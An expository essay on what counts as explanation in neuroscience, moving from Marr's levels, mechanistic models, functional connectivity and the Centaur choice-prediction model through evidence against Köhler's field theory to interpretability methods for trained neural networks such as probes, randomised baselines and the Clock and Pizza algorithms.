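In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information. The *computational* level covers what the system computes and why. The *algorithmic* level covers how it represents the information and what steps it takes. The *implementational* level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

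We can describe a device that adds 3 and 6 at three levels. At the computational level, it does addition, perhaps to move a character across the screen in a game. At the algorithmic level, it might write the numbers in binary, as 0011 and 0110, and add them column by column from the right, carrying a 1 whenever a column comes to two or more. The result is 1001, which is 9. It could instead start at 3 and count up by one six times, which is a different algorithm for the same computation. At the implementational level, either algorithm could run on transistors, relays or cogs.

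The two theories of reading that Price describes involve the same computation, getting from the letters of "yacht" to its sound, but propose different algorithms for it. Most brain maps don't show which algorithm the brain uses. Mack, Preston and Love's experiment on exemplars and prototypes was unusual because it compared two algorithms.

Van Bree uses Marr's levels to specify what a neural mechanism must include. The mechanism explains a computation, and it consists of the algorithm together with the parts that carry it out, so neither a list of neurons nor a computer model with no connection to the brain is enough. He also proposes testing whether we understand a mechanism by asking if we can work out what would happen if some part of it were different.

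The description of the adder passes this test. If someone cuts the wires that pass carries from one column to the next, 0011 plus 0110 will give 0101, so the machine will add 3 and 6 and get 5. It will still add 1 and 2 correctly, because that sum needs no carrying. Nobody could predict this pattern of errors from the chip's rhythms or from a list of the transistors that Donkey Kong needs.

### Explaining by mechanism

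In 2011, the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a standard for explanatory models in neuroscience. A model's variables should correspond to parts, activities or features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and the dependencies between the variables should correspond to causal relations between those parts. On their view, a model explains more when it meets these conditions more fully.

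Kaplan and Craver applied the standard to a famous model of finger movements. People can wag their index fingers in mirror image, or in parallel like windscreen wipers. If they start in parallel and speed up, at some point the fingers switch to mirror image. Let φ measure how far out of step the two movements are, with 0° for mirror image and 180° for parallel. According to the model, φ changes at the rate

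−*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ.

The parallel pattern is stable only while *b* is greater than *a*/4. The ratio of *b* to *a* falls as people move faster, so the model correctly predicts a sudden switch. But neither *a* nor *b* stands for a muscle, a nerve or a brain region. Kaplan and Craver therefore regard the equation as a precise description of something that still needs explaining.

A model can meet this standard while leaving out details that make no difference. Otherwise the standard would be hopeless for the human brain. The philosopher James Woodward, whom Eronen and Bringmann discuss, calls such details *conditionally irrelevant*. Once we know whether a gate in the adder outputs a 0 or a 1, its exact voltage doesn't matter to the sum. Uttal therefore assumes, in both his complexity premise and his pooling premise, that the details of single neurons make a difference to thought.

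### Explaining without a list of parts

Other philosophers think that some good explanations don't describe a mechanism at all. In 2014, Mazviita Chirimuuta gave the example of *normalization*, in which a neuron's response to its own input is divided by the total input to a group of neurons around it. A simple version is

response = 100 × own input / (10 + total input).

If two cells receive inputs of 30 and 10, their responses are 60 and 20. If the light becomes ten times brighter and the inputs rise to 300 and 100, the responses are about 73 and 24. The first cell still responds three times as strongly as the second, and neither response exceeds 100, which is useful because neurons have a maximum firing rate. This normalization occurs in many parts of the nervous system, and different circuits may carry it out in different ways. Chirimuuta holds that its efficiency explains why it is so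 common, whatever the circuits are.

Other explanations of this type cite the layout of a network. Suppose 20 neurons form a ring, and each connects only to its two neighbours. A signal needs ten steps to reach the opposite side. One connection across the ring cuts this to a single step and shortens many other routes. In 1998, Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz found that the worm's nervous system combines tight local clusters with shortcuts of this kind, which helps explain how it can pass information efficiently. Any network with that layout could do the same.

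A defender of mechanisms can reply that the shortcuts explain something only because they are real connections that carry signals. The normalization example is harder to answer this way, because it addresses why a nervous system would perform this computation. That question belongs to Marr's computational level, and it seems fair to call the answer an explanation. But Uttal wanted to know how neurons produce thought. An account of why a computation is useful can narrow the search for that mechanism, but it can't replace the mechanism.

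### Networks of correlations

The dispute has practical consequences for *functional connectivity*, one of the most common ways of analysing fMRI data. A researcher treats voxels or regions as the nodes of a network and connects two of them if their signals tend to rise and fall together. Two connected nodes may have no nerve fibres between them. If a third region sends the same fluctuating signal to both, and each adds independent noise with the same variance as that signal, their activity will correlate at 0.5 even though neither affects the other. Breathing and head movements can also produce correlations.

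Craver therefore denied in 2016 that these networks explain how the brain works. Kostić and Khalifa's *Does Functional Connectivity Explain?* quotes his complaint that "they don't model the right kinds of stuff". Voxels come from a grid scientists lay over the brain, so they needn't be working parts, and correlations aren't always causal relations. Woodward adds that no process runs along a correlation as a signal runs along a nerve.

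Kostić and Khalifa have argued elsewhere that explanations can be non-mechanistic, but here they accept their opponents' standard for the sake of argument. They reply that Craver and Woodward interpret the networks too narrowly, by asking only what each node and connection stands for. Researchers who use functional connectivity to explain something usually cite a property of the whole network, such as its average connectivity or its *hubs* (nodes with unusually important connections). A list of the worm's neurons and synapses wouldn't explain its efficiency either, until someone interpreted the overall layout. Kostić and Khalifa also point out that a correlation can be part of a causal explanation, as when wildfires start because high winds tend to coincide with dry weather.

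They are right that a network can represent more than its individual connections, but they play down an advantage of the worm's network, which is that its connections are synapses. A short path in it is therefore a route that a signal can take. In a network of correlations, region A may correlate with B and B with C when nothing travels from A to C, so the researcher has to show separately that a short path or a hub corresponds to something the brain does.

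In *On the nature of explanations offered by network science*, Bassett and Bertolero (2019) give a better defence by separating an explanation from the evidence for it. Their example is a dirt bike, whose chain transfers force from the engine to the back wheel. Breaking the chain stops the wheel, but removing the engine does too. The correlation between the chain's speed and the wheel's speed is therefore useful further evidence for the mechanism, though it isn't part of the mechanism.

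One proposed explanation is that *connector hubs*, regions whose connections are spread across many of the brain's subnetworks, combine information and help keep the subnetworks distinct. People with strong hubs tend to have more distinct subnetworks and do better on cognitive tests. Damage to the hubs makes the subnetworks less distinct and causes widespread difficulties. The correlations and the lesions together support the explanation more strongly than either would alone. But it is still only the outline of a mechanism, because it leaves out how hubs combine information.

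### Predicting choices without explaining them

A model can predict people's choices accurately without explaining them. A recent example is Centaur, introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). Centaur is a version of the language model Llama, trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. The dataset covers 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, all written out in ordinary language. The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest.

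They scored each model by its *negative log-likelihood*, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the choice a person made. A score of *s* means the model typically gave that choice a probability of *e*^−*s*.

| Model | Average score | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised psychological models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

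Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. It also did better when the team changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they gave it a game with three options after training it on similar games with two.

The team then tried to predict fMRI signals from Centaur's internal activity. In a study where 94 people each made 300 choices, Centaur's activity predicted the signals better than Llama's did. For five people reading sentences, the extra training improved the correlation by only 0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0002 to 0.013. These comparisons show that Centaur predicts brain activity slightly better than Llama, but they don't show that any part of Centaur corresponds to any part of a person.

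Some critics doubt whether Centaur even behaves like a person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that it is good at predicting someone's next choice from their earlier ones, but much worse at producing human-like behaviour by itself. It found this problem even in a task where Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur scored about as well as people. O'Grady (2025), in a news article for *Science*, reports complaints that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed.

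It is also unclear what information Centaur uses. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order always to answer "J". A person who followed this order would have stopped doing the original task, but Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did. On two of the tasks, it did so even when given only the list of earlier choices. Liu and Ding suspect that it relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

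This can be only part of the explanation, because Centaur did better still with the original text. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and hid the content of what participants saw and the feedback they received. This removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training and left them worse than chance. So models of this type do use the details of the task, at least when they have them.

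But Oh and Gobet agree with the critics that such models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". In their own results, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a language model, could predict new participants as well as their copy of Centaur, which has 70 billion. The predictions therefore don't show which of the two, if either, works as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the same point about any comparison based only on outputs, and the same problem arose with machines A and C.

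Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur proposes no cognitive mechanism and that the same method could fit almost any regular data. No serious theory of memory would allow memories to become steadily easier to recall over time, but a language model could learn to predict people with such memories as readily as it learns to predict real people. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues similarly object that the basic limits of human cognition do not constrain the model.

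Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a theory, and one of their examples shows how a predictor can help. People chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product positively. Another language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The team turned this hypothesis into a formal model and compared it with Centaur using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better. The formal model scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5.

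They then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well. In these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The team therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the number of ratings and the reliability of the experts. The revised model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, so its fit doesn't make it more explanatory. It is a better candidate for an explanation because its steps, which anyone can read, are a hypothesis about what people weigh up and how they combine it. Nobody has yet shown which parts of the brain carry out these steps.

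### Explaining without being the only candidate

Suppose the clerk sorts her exam papers by insertion, but an observer in the corridor can't rule out that she is swapping neighbouring papers. If he later looks through the window and sees her inserting papers, he has ruled out swapping, but the insertion theory explains no more than it did before.

A theory can therefore explain a system even while it has rivals, but we can't be sure that it does until those rivals are ruled out. A theory can be either sufficient or necessary, and either descriptive or explanatory, which gives four possibilities.

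| | Descriptive | Explanatory |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient** | Centaur. Its calculations can generate many human choices, but nobody has shown that people make those calculations. | Sorting by insertion, or either theory of reading. Each proposes a full set of steps, and a rival fits the evidence too. |
| **Necessary** | Blank. A theory that proposes no mechanism can't propose the only possible one. | The engineers' account of the 6502, given its complete wiring diagram and the known behaviour of its transistors. |

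Moore's boxes come closest to filling the blank cell. An experimenter who knows that a box has at most four states can press enough times to be certain that its lamp will alternate forever. Only that description of the lamp's behavior then fits the evidence, but she still can't tell whether the box contains machine A or machine C.

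## What can evidence from other sciences rule out?

When brain scans are consistent with two theories of a mental ability, researchers can look for other kinds of evidence. Nerve signals travel at a known speed, some calculations would take any brain too long, and animals with very different brains can do some of the same things. Any of these facts may rule out one of the theories. Evidence of this kind has already eliminated some well-known theories, though Uttal reasonably doubted that such "converging methods" would lead to a necessary theory of thought.

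### Why a second method helps more than a second scan

Suppose a psychologist thinks there is a 50% chance that a brain region contributes to some task. Her method gives a positive result for 80% of the regions that contribute and 20% of those that don't. One positive result raises the probability to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%.

She then tries a second method, which is just as accurate but makes its mistakes for unrelated reasons. Both methods will be positive for 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the regions that contribute, but for only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the rest. If both are positive, the probability that the region contributes rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%.

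If she instead repeats the first method, and any error in the first result would recur each time, the probability stays at 80%, even after a hundred repetitions. Repeating a scan protects against chance errors, which vary between scans, but not against an error built into the method.

Two different methods can also share some of their errors. Suppose that in one study out of ten, people hold their breath during the harder task. This increases the blood flow to the brain and makes both methods positive whether or not the region contributes. If each method still gives a false positive 20% of the time overall, its rate in the other nine studies must be one in nine. For a region that doesn't contribute, the chance that both are positive is then

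0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11,

instead of 0.04. Two positive results now make the probability about 85%, so the second method has added five percentage points instead of fourteen.

Functional MRI and near-infrared spectroscopy both depend on the blood supply, so participants holding their breath could distort the results of both. It wouldn't distort the results of a lesion study in stroke patients. But all three methods may use the same task, and if a test of "attention" measures how well people stay awake, scans, lesion studies and stimulation studies can all produce evidence for the wrong process. Uttal's criticism that mental terms are ill-defined is therefore also a reason to be careful when different methods give the same result.

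The philosopher William Bechtel's *The Epistemology of Evidence in Cognitive Neuroscience* gives two more reasons. A new technique is most valuable where no older one can produce results, so there are no older results to compare with its own. Researchers also often adjust a new technique until its results match those of an older one, so agreement between the two shows that the new technique has been calibrated but doesn't independently confirm the results. The agreement may even be only verbal. Bechtel notes that the areas different researchers call "Broca's area" vary considerably and sometimes don't overlap at all.

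### Currents in the visual cortex

Köhler's theory of electric fields, which Teller used as an ambitious example of analogy, illustrates what several kinds of evidence can rule out. Köhler helped found Gestalt psychology, which holds that what people perceive has properties that can't be derived from its separate parts. Its founding experiment was Max Wertheimer's study of apparent movement. When two lines appear in different places, one after the other at the right interval, people see a single moving line.

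In *Gestalt Psychology Today* (1959), Köhler argued that if this movement results from an interaction between the two lines, the interaction must take place outside what the person perceives, because she sees only the movement. He concluded that brain processes are already interacting by the time a scene appears.

Many mechanisms could produce such an interaction, and Köhler proposed a specific one. According to *Wolfgang Köhler* (2002), a National Academy of Sciences memoir, he believed that the world looks as it does because electrical currents in the visual cortex have the same structure as what we see. These currents would spread through the tissue instead of following nerve fibres from cell to cell.

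Gestalt psychologists called this sameness of structure *isomorphism*. In mathematics, an isomorphism pairs each element of one system with exactly one element of the other. Luchins and Luchins (1999) explain in *Isomorphism in Gestalt Theory* that the Gestalt version requires only that the structures be similar. Köhler admitted that molecular events in the brain don't look much like experience. He expected to find the likeness on a larger scale, for instance in the continuity of the visual field and the way objects stand out from it. Uttal, by contrast, thought that large-scale activity leaves out what matters.

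The theory predicted that looking at one figure for a long time would change how the next one appears, because a current can alter the tissue it flows through. Köhler and Hans Wallach found such after-effects. In 1949, Köhler and Richard Held recorded steady currents from the scalp over the visual cortex, and the direction of flow changed in time with an object moving back and forth. But the National Academy of Sciences memoir points out that the after-effects may have a different explanation. It also notes that Köhler never proved that the currents play the part in perception he gave them, so they might have been a by-product.

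An intervention could test whether the shape a monkey sees is the shape of an electric current in its visual cortex. A metal bar in a tray of salt water changes the path of any current flowing through the water. If the theory is right, metal in the monkey's visual cortex should therefore change what it sees. In 1951, Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes laid strips of gold foil on the visual cortex of one monkey and stuck gold pins into that of another. Both monkeys could still tell apart the figures they had learned to distinguish before the operation.

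Roger Sperry, who had worked under Lashley, went further with his colleagues in 1955. They trained cats to pick out a triangle from shapes very like it. In some cats they then made criss-crossing cuts throughout the visual cortex. In others they inserted many pieces of tantalum wire, which conducts electricity, or plates of mica, which doesn't. According to Theodore Voneida, in *Roger Wolcott Sperry*, none of these operations had any adverse effect on how the cortex functioned. (Voneida was a friend and former colleague of Sperry's, and his memoir is an admiring one.)

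Köhler did not accept that these experiments had refuted him, and his theory could be defended in several ways. When a steady current passes from wet tissue into metal, charge builds up at the boundary and opposes the current, so the gold may have diverted much less current than Lashley supposed. The figures might also have looked distorted to the monkeys but still different from each other.

Sperry's experiments are harder to explain away. His cats had to distinguish shapes so similar that even a modest distortion should have confused them. Charge build-up could have caused errors with both gold and tantalum, so the tantalum result adds less to Lashley's than it might seem to. But charge build-up can't explain the results with mica, which is supposed to block current, or with cuts. Together, the different operations are therefore stronger evidence than more tests with gold pins would have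 been.

Köhler's best objection was that the cats had done too well. Such severe damage to the cortex should have impaired vision on any theory, so perhaps the cats were using some cue that the experimenters had missed. The same error would then affect all three operations. But not every theory predicts an impairment. Voneida explains that the fibres most important for perception run vertically through the thickness of the cortex, so vertical cuts would leave most of them intact. The neuroscientist Karl Pribram later obtained a similar result by using a chemical cream to disturb the electrical activity of monkeys' visual cortex. The monkeys still recognised patterns they knew, but learned new ones much more slowly.

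Sperry's results also counted against Lashley's own theory, which held that waves of activity spread across the cortex and form interference patterns. But eliminating these theories didn't explain how a cat recognises a triangle. Sperry wrote in an article for Caltech's magazine that the brain events underlying even the simplest mental activity remained "quite obscure".

### Which field theory failed

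Several claims that resemble Köhler's are compatible with what happened to the cats.

| Claim | What the implants and cuts show |
|---|---|
| The shape an animal sees is the shape of a current spreading through its visual cortex. | Strong evidence against it. |
| Some large-scale pattern in the cortex has the same structure as what the animal sees. | Little, because the pattern could consist of signals between neurons. |
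| Electric fields affect when nearby neurons fire. | Little, because a slight effect on timing need not change what the animal sees. |
| Conscious experiences are identical with certain electromagnetic patterns. | Evidence against it only if the operations would have disrupted those patterns. |

Wertheimer's original suggestion was less specific than Köhler's and has held up better. He proposed only that brain processes interact laterally when people see apparent movement. Walter Ehrenstein reports in *Gestalt Issues in Modern Neuroscience* that modern research has confirmed and extended this idea.

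Electric fields have also returned in a smaller role. In 2010, Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick exposed slices of ferret visual cortex to fields about as weak as those the brain produces, and found that the fields altered the rhythm of the neurons' activity. Other researchers have since proposed that fields help keep neural activity stable while someone holds something in memory, with neurons still carrying the signals.

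Susan Pockett goes further and proposes that experiences are identical with electromagnetic patterns of a certain three-dimensional shape. She derives seven predictions from this and considers four already confirmed. A theorist risks little by predicting evidence she already knows about, so the other three predictions matter more.

### Speed, calculation and growth

Behaviourists once explained skilled sequences of movement as chains, in which the sensation from each movement triggers the next. In another paper from 1951, Lashley objected that a musician's fingers can make 16 movements a second, or one about every 62 milliseconds, in an order that keeps changing. A nerve signal travelling at 50 metres a second takes about 40 milliseconds to go a metre up the arm and back, and people take more than 100 milliseconds to respond to a touch. The brain must therefore prepare later movements before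 it receives sensations from the earlier ones. This example is awkward for Uttal because the timing was evidence against a behaviourist theory and for a process that nobody could observe directly.

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made the argument more general in 1982. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, yet people can recognise a picture or a word in a few hundred. At five milliseconds a step, half a second allows only 100 consecutive steps. Someone who knows 5,000 faces therefore can't recognise one that quickly by comparing it with each face she remembers in turn, which would take 25 seconds even at one step per comparison. Her brain could still make all the comparisons at once, so the limit rules out only serial comparison.

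The limit is much less useful for slow thought. Someone who considers a job offer for a minute has time for 12,000 steps, and few theories of decision-making need more than that. Timing therefore rules out the most theories in the study of perception, where Uttal was least pessimistic.

Some theories fail because the calculation they propose would take too long, even for a brain that does many things at once. The philosopher Paul Thagard has suggested that people decide what to believe by finding the most coherent arrangement of their beliefs. A person should accept or reject two beliefs together if they support each other, and accept only one if they conflict. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to sort a hundred beliefs into accepted and rejected. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons could check 200 of these ways every second, the search would take more than two billion years.

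This problem belongs to a class called *NP-hard*. There may be a quicker method than checking every arrangement, but nobody has found a method that is fast in every case for any problem in this class, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argues that a theory of cognition should not require people to solve problems that no realistic brain could solve in the time available.

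Van Rooij doesn't reject every theory that involves an NP-hard problem. The time needed to solve such a problem may grow explosively with only one of its features, and that feature may be small in real life. Suppose that only five pairs of the hundred beliefs conflict. Then at most ten beliefs are involved in conflicts, and there are at most 1,024 ways to accept or reject them. For each of these, a well-known fast method can find the best arrangement of the other beliefs. So the constraint rules out the theory that people can find the best arrangement for any set of beliefs. Thagard could still be right if people's beliefs contain few conflicts, which psychologists can investigate.

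Evidence about development can also eliminate theories. Sperry cut the optic nerves of amphibians, turned their eyes upside down, and let the nerves grow back. If the brain learned from experience which fibre came from which part of the eye, the animals should have come to see normally. But Voneida reports that they behaved as though the world were upside down and reversed from left to right, and no amount of training changed this. The nerve fibres had apparently grown back to their old destinations, even though the resulting connections were useless to the animal.

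This result can't be applied directly to people. In the 1890s, George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down, and within days he could get around fairly well. His experience shows that people can compensate for an inverted view in a way that Sperry's amphibians could not. It doesn't contradict Sperry's result, because his eyes and nerves were untouched.

Comparisons between species are most useful against claims that some kind of brain tissue is indispensable. Birds don't have the six-layered cortex that mammals have. Yet in *Cognition without Cortex* (2016), Onur Güntürkün and Thomas Bugnyar review experiments in which crows and parrots did about as well as apes on a range of difficult tasks. Such tasks therefore don't require a six-layered cortex, although mammals may still depend on theirs.

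Comparisons between human and monkey brains can become circular. Bechtel describes how researchers identify the human counterpart of a monkey brain area by looking for a place that responds to the same stimuli. Researchers who match areas this way can't then cite the matching responses as evidence that the areas work alike.

### The salesman's 77,000 years

Van Rooij uses the difficulty of a calculation to criticise theories of what brains do. Uttal used such difficulty to argue that scientists will never be able to analyse brains neuron by neuron. One of his examples was the travelling-salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a list of stops. He cited an estimate that an exhaustive search would take 77,000 years for 21 stops.

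The arithmetic is right. From a fixed starting point, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 orders in which to visit the other 20 stops, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A computer checking a million orders per second would take about 77,000 years.

But the salesman doesn't need to check them all. If he has visited stops 2, 3 and 4 and is now at stop 5, he could have visited the first three in six orders. The same stops remain whichever order he chose, so only the shortest of the six can be part of the best round trip. He can rule out the other five, along with every round trip that begins with one of them.

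This method is called *dynamic programming*, and mathematicians published it for this problem in 1962. It stores the shortest route through each set of stops for each possible last stop, then extends each route to every possible next stop. For 21 stops, this takes about 21² × 2²¹ steps, or 9 × 10⁸. At a million steps a second, the computer finishes in about 15 minutes.

The 77,000-year figure therefore applies only to exhaustive search. To show that a problem is beyond reach, one has to show that every method is too slow. Mathematicians haven't done that even for the travelling salesman problem, and Uttal's example doesn't come close to doing it for the brain.

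With 60 stops, dynamic programming would need about 4 × 10²¹ steps, which would take the same computer 130 million years. Other methods do much better on many real maps. In 1954, George Dantzig and two colleagues found the shortest tour of 49 American cities, largely by hand, and in 2006 a team solved a problem with 85,900 points. Each of these methods uses some regularity that exhaustive search does not use.

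All of them also start with a list of distances, and neuroscientists have no such list for the brain. Suppose an animal has 20 neurons and some behaviour fails only when a particular ten of them are silent. There are 184,756 sets of ten. If nothing else about the neurons hints at which set it is, a researcher may have to try nearly all of them, because no calculation can supply the missing information. But if each neuron makes a separate contribution and these add up, she can work out the effect of silencing any set from 20 experiments, one for each neuron.

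Uttal's argument is therefore only as strong as the case for thinking that neurons interact in arbitrary ways. Nobody knows how arbitrary their interactions are, and the answer may differ from one circuit to another. Faster computers also wouldn't remove all of his worry. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor in the 6502 microprocessor, and the standard analyses still didn't reveal how it worked.

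### Theories nobody has thought of

Uttal's doubt about converging methods is correct as a point of logic. If a brain scan is compatible with one set of theories and response times with another, combining the evidence still leaves every theory that belongs to both sets. There may be many of these, just as there were always rival machines that fitted Moore's data.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford raises a more practical version of this worry in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists commonly list the possible explanations, eliminate all but one and accept the one that is left. This works only if the true explanation is on the list. Stanford argues from the history of science that it often isn't, because scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted their evidence just as well. He calls this the problem of *unconceived alternatives*.

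One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin supposed that every part of a parent's body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and form the corresponding parts of the child. On this theory, the parent's body causes the child's. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might be alike because both had grown from the same inherited material, although his evidence would have fitted that idea too.

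Eliminating rival theories can still leave the survivor more likely false than true. Suppose a psychologist gives each of three theories of reasoning a probability of 20%, leaving 40% for the chance that the truth is something nobody has thought of. She then eliminates two of the three. If the unknown theory would fit her results as well as the survivor does, the survivor's probability rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 33%, and the probability that all three were wrong rises to 67%. If she had left no probability for an unknown theory, she would now be certain of the survivor.

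The 40% is a guess, and it is hard to say how well an unknown theory fits. But the possibility is real, since Henson's follow-up experiment on memory pointed to a third theory.

Stanford's problem is much less serious for the theories that elimination rules out. Even if an undiscovered theory of vision turned out to be true, it wouldn't rescue the idea that shapes are currents in the cortex, since the cats would still have recognised their triangles. The problem is also less serious when the alternatives cover every possibility. Either training can correct the vision of an animal with rotated eyes or it can't, and Sperry found that it couldn't. But his theory that chemical codes guide each fibre to its place was only one possible explanation. Voneida admires it greatly but acknowledges that more recent studies have challenged it.

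Unconceived alternatives are a problem for Uttal too. He doubted that any combination of methods would succeed, but he was judging by the methods he knew about and had not foreseen the control over chosen neurons that Marshel and colleagues achieved.

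## Do the same limits apply to trained neural networks?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable *weights*, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total to get its *activation*, the number it sends on. *Training* changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors in the network's output. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude is a very large network, trained first to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

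A network that computes XOR can be small enough to follow by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. The first unit adds the inputs. The second adds them, subtracts 1, and gives 0 if the result is negative. The output is the first unit's activation minus twice the second's.

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
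| 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Training adjusts billions of weights in a large network, and the engineers who trained it don't know how it produces its answers. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find out, and they have advantages that brain scientists lack. They can record every activation, repeat a run exactly, and set any unit to any value. They can make identical copies, like those that Moore's experimenter had. They know the training objective, and they can compare the trained network with an untrained one. They don't have to pool anything, so Uttal's second premise doesn't apply. But Jonas and Kording had similar access to their microprocessor, and that access wasn't enough to explain how it worked.

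### Probes and dead fish

A *probe* is a classifier that researchers train to read some property of the input from a network's activations, much as they decode patterns of brain activity. For example, a probe might label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. It can do this accurately even if the network has not learned grammar, because the activations may merely reveal which word is present, and the probe can memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. Researchers used to take high accuracy as evidence that the network itself had learned grammar.

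A probe's accuracy depends on how well the probe itself can learn, as well as on what the network represents. To separate the two, John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019). No language model can have learned these labels, so the probe's accuracy on them measures how well it memorises. Suppose one probe scores 97% on real grammar and 92% on random labels, while a simpler one scores 96% and 70%. The simpler probe is much better evidence about the network, although its accuracy on grammar is slightly lower. Hewitt and Liang found that simple probes did have a larger gap between the two scores.

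*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks, which give words random labels, are an unnatural comparison. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. Researchers still use control tasks, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

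An untrained network provides a tougher comparison, and the idea has a famous precedent in brain imaging. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that appeared to respond to the task because it tested many voxels without allowing for chance. If each of 50,000 voxels has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck, about 50 will pass even if none respond to the task.

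*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to networks with random weights, which can't contain any learned mechanism. One experiment used probes on the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was favourable. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained model. But no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results of the same analysis on 100 randomised versions of BERT, although the later layers were starting to do better.

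A probe can predict a review's sentiment from a network with random weights because the network still turns different words into different numbers. Its activations show which words the review contains, and the probe itself can learn that "awful" suggests a negative review. Correcting for the number of tests, which removed the false positives in the salmon study, doesn't help here because the information really is in the activations, even though the network hasn't done anything useful with it.

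Another experiment concerned claims that language models contain something like a map of the world. A probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. Using activations from before the main layers, it accounted for about 45% of the variation. This fell to about 38% when the names were passed through randomised layers, and was somewhat higher than that with trained layers. Training the layers therefore added geographical structure, but much less than a comparison with guessing alone would have suggested.

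### Two pathways that each suffice

Researchers therefore prefer to intervene. They look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that produces some behaviour, and commonly test it by switching off everything else. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which this test doesn't identify a single circuit. An input, either on or off, is copied to two units, A and B, and the output is on if either unit is on. A alone, B alone, and both together all produce the right output, so three circuits pass the test. Preferring the smallest one still leaves two candidates, because A and B are interchangeable.

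This is degeneracy, as with the clerk's desk lamp and window. A researcher can tell the circuits apart by forcing A or B on while the input is off. The output comes on in both cases. The circuit that contains only B wrongly predicts that it will stay off when she forces A on, and the circuit that contains only A makes the same error for B. Only the circuit with both units predicts both results.

She could choose the right interventions because she already knew about the two pathways. In large networks, removing an apparently important component often changes little because other components compensate, and nobody has a list of which ones do so under which conditions.

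### The clock and the pizza

Adding 8 and 6 on a twelve-hour clock gives 2, which is an example of *modular addition*. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network did this kind of addition. As *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarises their result, the network turns each number into a rotation, combines the rotations using a trigonometric identity, and compares the result with each possible answer. On the clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 becomes 240 degrees and 6 becomes 180. They add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 hours.

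*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that similar networks often use a different method. They place the two numbers on the rim of the clock and find the point halfway between them. For 8 and 6, which add up to 2 on a clock, this midpoint lies in the direction of 7. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it lies at 1, on the other end of the same diameter. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint somewhere on that diameter, and every other answer has its own diameter. The diameters cut the clock face into slices like a pizza, and the network can identify the answer from the diameter that the midpoint falls on.

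The exception is a pair of opposite numbers, such as 10 and 4. Their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which is on every diameter and so can't identify the answer. On a clock with 59 hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the signal is weak for pairs that nearly are. Researchers can therefore tell the methods apart by checking whether the network's preference for the right answer weakens when the two numbers are nearly opposite, as it should with the "Pizza" method, or doesn't depend on the distance between them, as expected with the "Clock" method. The weak signal may also explain why networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza method at once. Each copy can arrange the numbers differently around its circle, so a pair that is nearly opposite in one is close together in another.

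Both kinds of network learned the same task, so the algorithm can't be inferred from what the training rewarded. Small changes in a network's design could switch it abruptly from one method to the other. A researcher who had studied only one design might well have concluded that networks use the Clock for modular addition.

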